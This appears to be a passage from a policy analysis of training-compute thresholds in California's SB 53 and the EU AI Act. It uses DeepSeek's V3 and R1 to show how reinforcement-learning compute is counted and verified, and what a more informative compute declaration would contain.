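California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, SB 53, was signed in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the law covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also describes the count as cumulative. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* states that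 a large developer is one whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

V3 and R1 each reach about 3 percent of California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Another company that trained DeepSeek's model further would also be at 3 percent if it had to count DeepSeek's pretraining, and at 0.035 percent if it counted only its own training. Whether the pretraining counts would matter more for a larger base model. Adding 1 percent to a model trained with 9.95 × 10^25 FLOP would bring the total just over California's threshold, but the addition would be far below the EU's limit for modified models.

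| Case | EU threshold of 10^25 | EU limit for modifications | California threshold of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek trains V3 | 33% | Does not apply | 3.3% |
| DeepSeek trains R1 | 33% | Does not apply | 3.3% |
| Another company trains V3-Base as R1 | Not assessed separately | At most 3% | 0.035 or 3.3% |

SB 1047, an earlier California bill that did not become law, had a separate threshold for fine-tuning. A California State Assembly analysis puts it at 3 × 10^25 operations, more than 800 times R1's additional training. The legislature did anticipate the general problem in SB 53. In the bill's findings, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), it notes that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

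### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend training compute as an initial filter. Regulators would use it to pick out models that deserve a closer look, then use other evidence to decide what to require of the developer. False alarms are acceptable at this stage because the closer look can correct them. EU developers above the threshold, for example, may argue that their model lacks the capabilities the law covers. Missing a model is harder to correct because nobody is required to examine it. If R1's abilities had been a cause for concern, the filter would have missed it because its compute total was low.

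In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Ord bases his criticism on the growing role of inference, and he distinguishes between inference after a model's release and inference during its training. More inference after release weakens a training threshold because the model's ability then depends partly on how much compute its users use. Inference during training includes generating rollouts, and regulators can add that compute to the total, as the EU does. For R1, this would make the declared figure more accurate but would not improve predictions of the model's ability, since the additional compute was only 1 percent of the total.

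*Beyond Training* (2026) describes an emerging view in the research literature that training thresholds remain useful for screening but are not enough on their own. It notes that the inference compute used to get more ability from a model is sometimes comparable to that of a small training run. It sorts proposals for governing inference into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and rates how close each is to practical use. It criticizes engineers and policy researchers for developing these proposals without much reference to each other's work.

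Heim and Koessler discuss an alternative called effective compute, which adjusts the raw total for better methods. If R1's training improved its mathematics as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have, its effective compute for mathematics would be 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU threshold. For factual recall, it would be close to the raw figure. A regulator would therefore have to choose which abilities to measure, and someone would have to test the model to calculate the adjustment.

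Testing a model directly avoids having to infer its capabilities from compute, and almost any test of mathematical reasoning would have distinguished R1 from V3. But a regulator can test a model only once it exists, and needs either the weights or the developer's cooperation, which a rival state may refuse to provide. The results also depend on how many tokens and attempts the tester allows. A treaty body would still want compute figures mainly because of these limits.

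Another option is to base the threshold on a developer's total spending, which would include experiments, failed runs and data preparation that a count for one model can leave out. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had spent far more on Nvidia chips than its final runs for V3 and R1 cost, so a spending threshold could have drawn attention to the company even though neither model reached a compute threshold. SB 53's revenue test also covers the whole company, but it applies only to developers that also meet the compute test.

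Spending thresholds would miss small companies that build on published weights. A company that already had suitable examples for the cold start could repeat R1's additional training for about $92,000 in GPU time. At that price, how widely the base model is available may matter more than the budget of whoever trains it further. A spending threshold would also cover large companies that spend mostly on serving customers, so regulators would need to separate research spending from ordinary business spending.

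### Why reinforcement learning is harder to observe

A verifier might try to check a declaration by looking at data centres. Pretraining is relatively easy to notice because it occupies many chips continuously for a long time. V3's pretraining used 2,048 chips for about 54 days. R1-Zero and R1 together used 512 chips for less than 12 days, which is easy to overlook among a company's other activities.

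Reinforcement learning also consists largely of generating text, as does serving customers on the same chips. By the earlier rough calculation, waiting for the longest answers could account for almost three quarters of R1-Zero's running time. Each round of generation is followed by a training pass, which ordinary use doesn't have, but this pass takes less time. An observer who sees only that the chips are busy, or how much electricity they use, may be unable to tell training from ordinary use.

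Even a verifier who knows the GPU-hours can estimate compute less precisely for reinforcement learning than for pretraining, because utilization is less certain. Using Epoch AI's utilization ranges, the high estimate is four times the low one for reinforcement learning and a little over twice the low one for pretraining.

Reinforcement-learning runs become easier for outsiders to detect as developers put more compute into them. A run on xAI's cluster of 200,000 GPUs would be easy to notice, although an observer might still mistake it for customer use. Small runs like R1's are the hardest to observe, and they can still produce large gains in a model that has had little prior reasoning training.

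### A more informative declaration

A verifier would learn much more from a declaration that described how the developer used the compute:

| Information | What R1's declaration would have contained | How a verifier could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate totals for pretraining and later training, in FLOP and GPU-hours | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 2.66 million hours; about 3.5 × 10^22 in 147,000 | Chip and cloud records; plausible utilization |
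| Origin of the base model | V3-Base, from the same company | Comparison of the weights, if available |
| Active parameters and pretraining tokens | 37 billion; 14.8 trillion | The product, times 6, should match the FLOP |
| Reinforcement-learning steps, rollouts per step and average length | For R1-Zero, 10,400 steps of 512 rollouts; length not published | Comparison with the GPU-hours; training logs |
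| Source of the fine-tuning examples | Mostly R1-Zero and later R1 models, with help from V3 and human annotators | Difficult without the data |
| Inference budget for each task | About 9,000 tokens for a competition problem | Measurement, if the model is public; otherwise chip numbers give only an upper limit |
| Scores before and after reinforcement learning | For R1-Zero, 15.6 and 77.9 percent on AIME 2024 | Testing the model |

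The separate totals would have been the simplest improvement. They would have shown the verifier that DeepSeek had done far more post-training than the 5,000 GPU-hours it reported for V3, though they do not predict R1's scores. The verifier can also check many of the numbers against one another. R1's estimated 3.5 × 10^22 FLOP in 147,000 GPU-hours implies a utilization of about 7 percent, which is plausible for reinforcement learning. A declared total ten times lower for the same hours would imply less than 1 percent, which would give the verifier reason to ask for an explanation. Such checks are better at finding mistakes than deliberate misstatements.

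Knowing the number of rollouts is valuable because guesses can be very wrong, as Epoch AI's early estimate for R1-Zero was. Knowing their average length too would remove most of the remaining uncertainty.

The inference budget is harder to determine because it can change after the declaration. At the speed of DeepSeek's public service, the 2,048 chips that pretrained V3 could generate about 36 million 9,000-token answers a day. A verifier who knew the number of chips could calculate this limit, but could not tell how the answers were divided between customers and a few very difficult problems.

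The EU already asks for some of this information, though mostly after the first declaration. A developer whose model reaches the threshold must tell the Commission the compute total and how it estimated it. If the developer wants an exemption, it should add actual or forecast benchmark results, and the Commission strongly advises it to describe the model's size, training techniques, expected tool use and other features. A developer that accepts the classification can leave these details out.

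Developers also have to keep technical documentation that the EU's AI Office can request. It covers the number of parameters, the training methods, the compute and the training time, so it would have revealed R1's reinforcement learning, though not necessarily a separate total for the compute it used. But developers of free and open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from providing this documentation, and the exemption would cover V3 and R1 if their licences qualified.

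The Commission could require separate totals without new legislation. The Act allows it to amend the list of required documentation and to specify how developers calculate compute, so that their figures are comparable and verifiable. Common technical standards may take longer. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing updated in October 2026, the Commission had not yet asked the European standards bodies to write any for general-purpose models.
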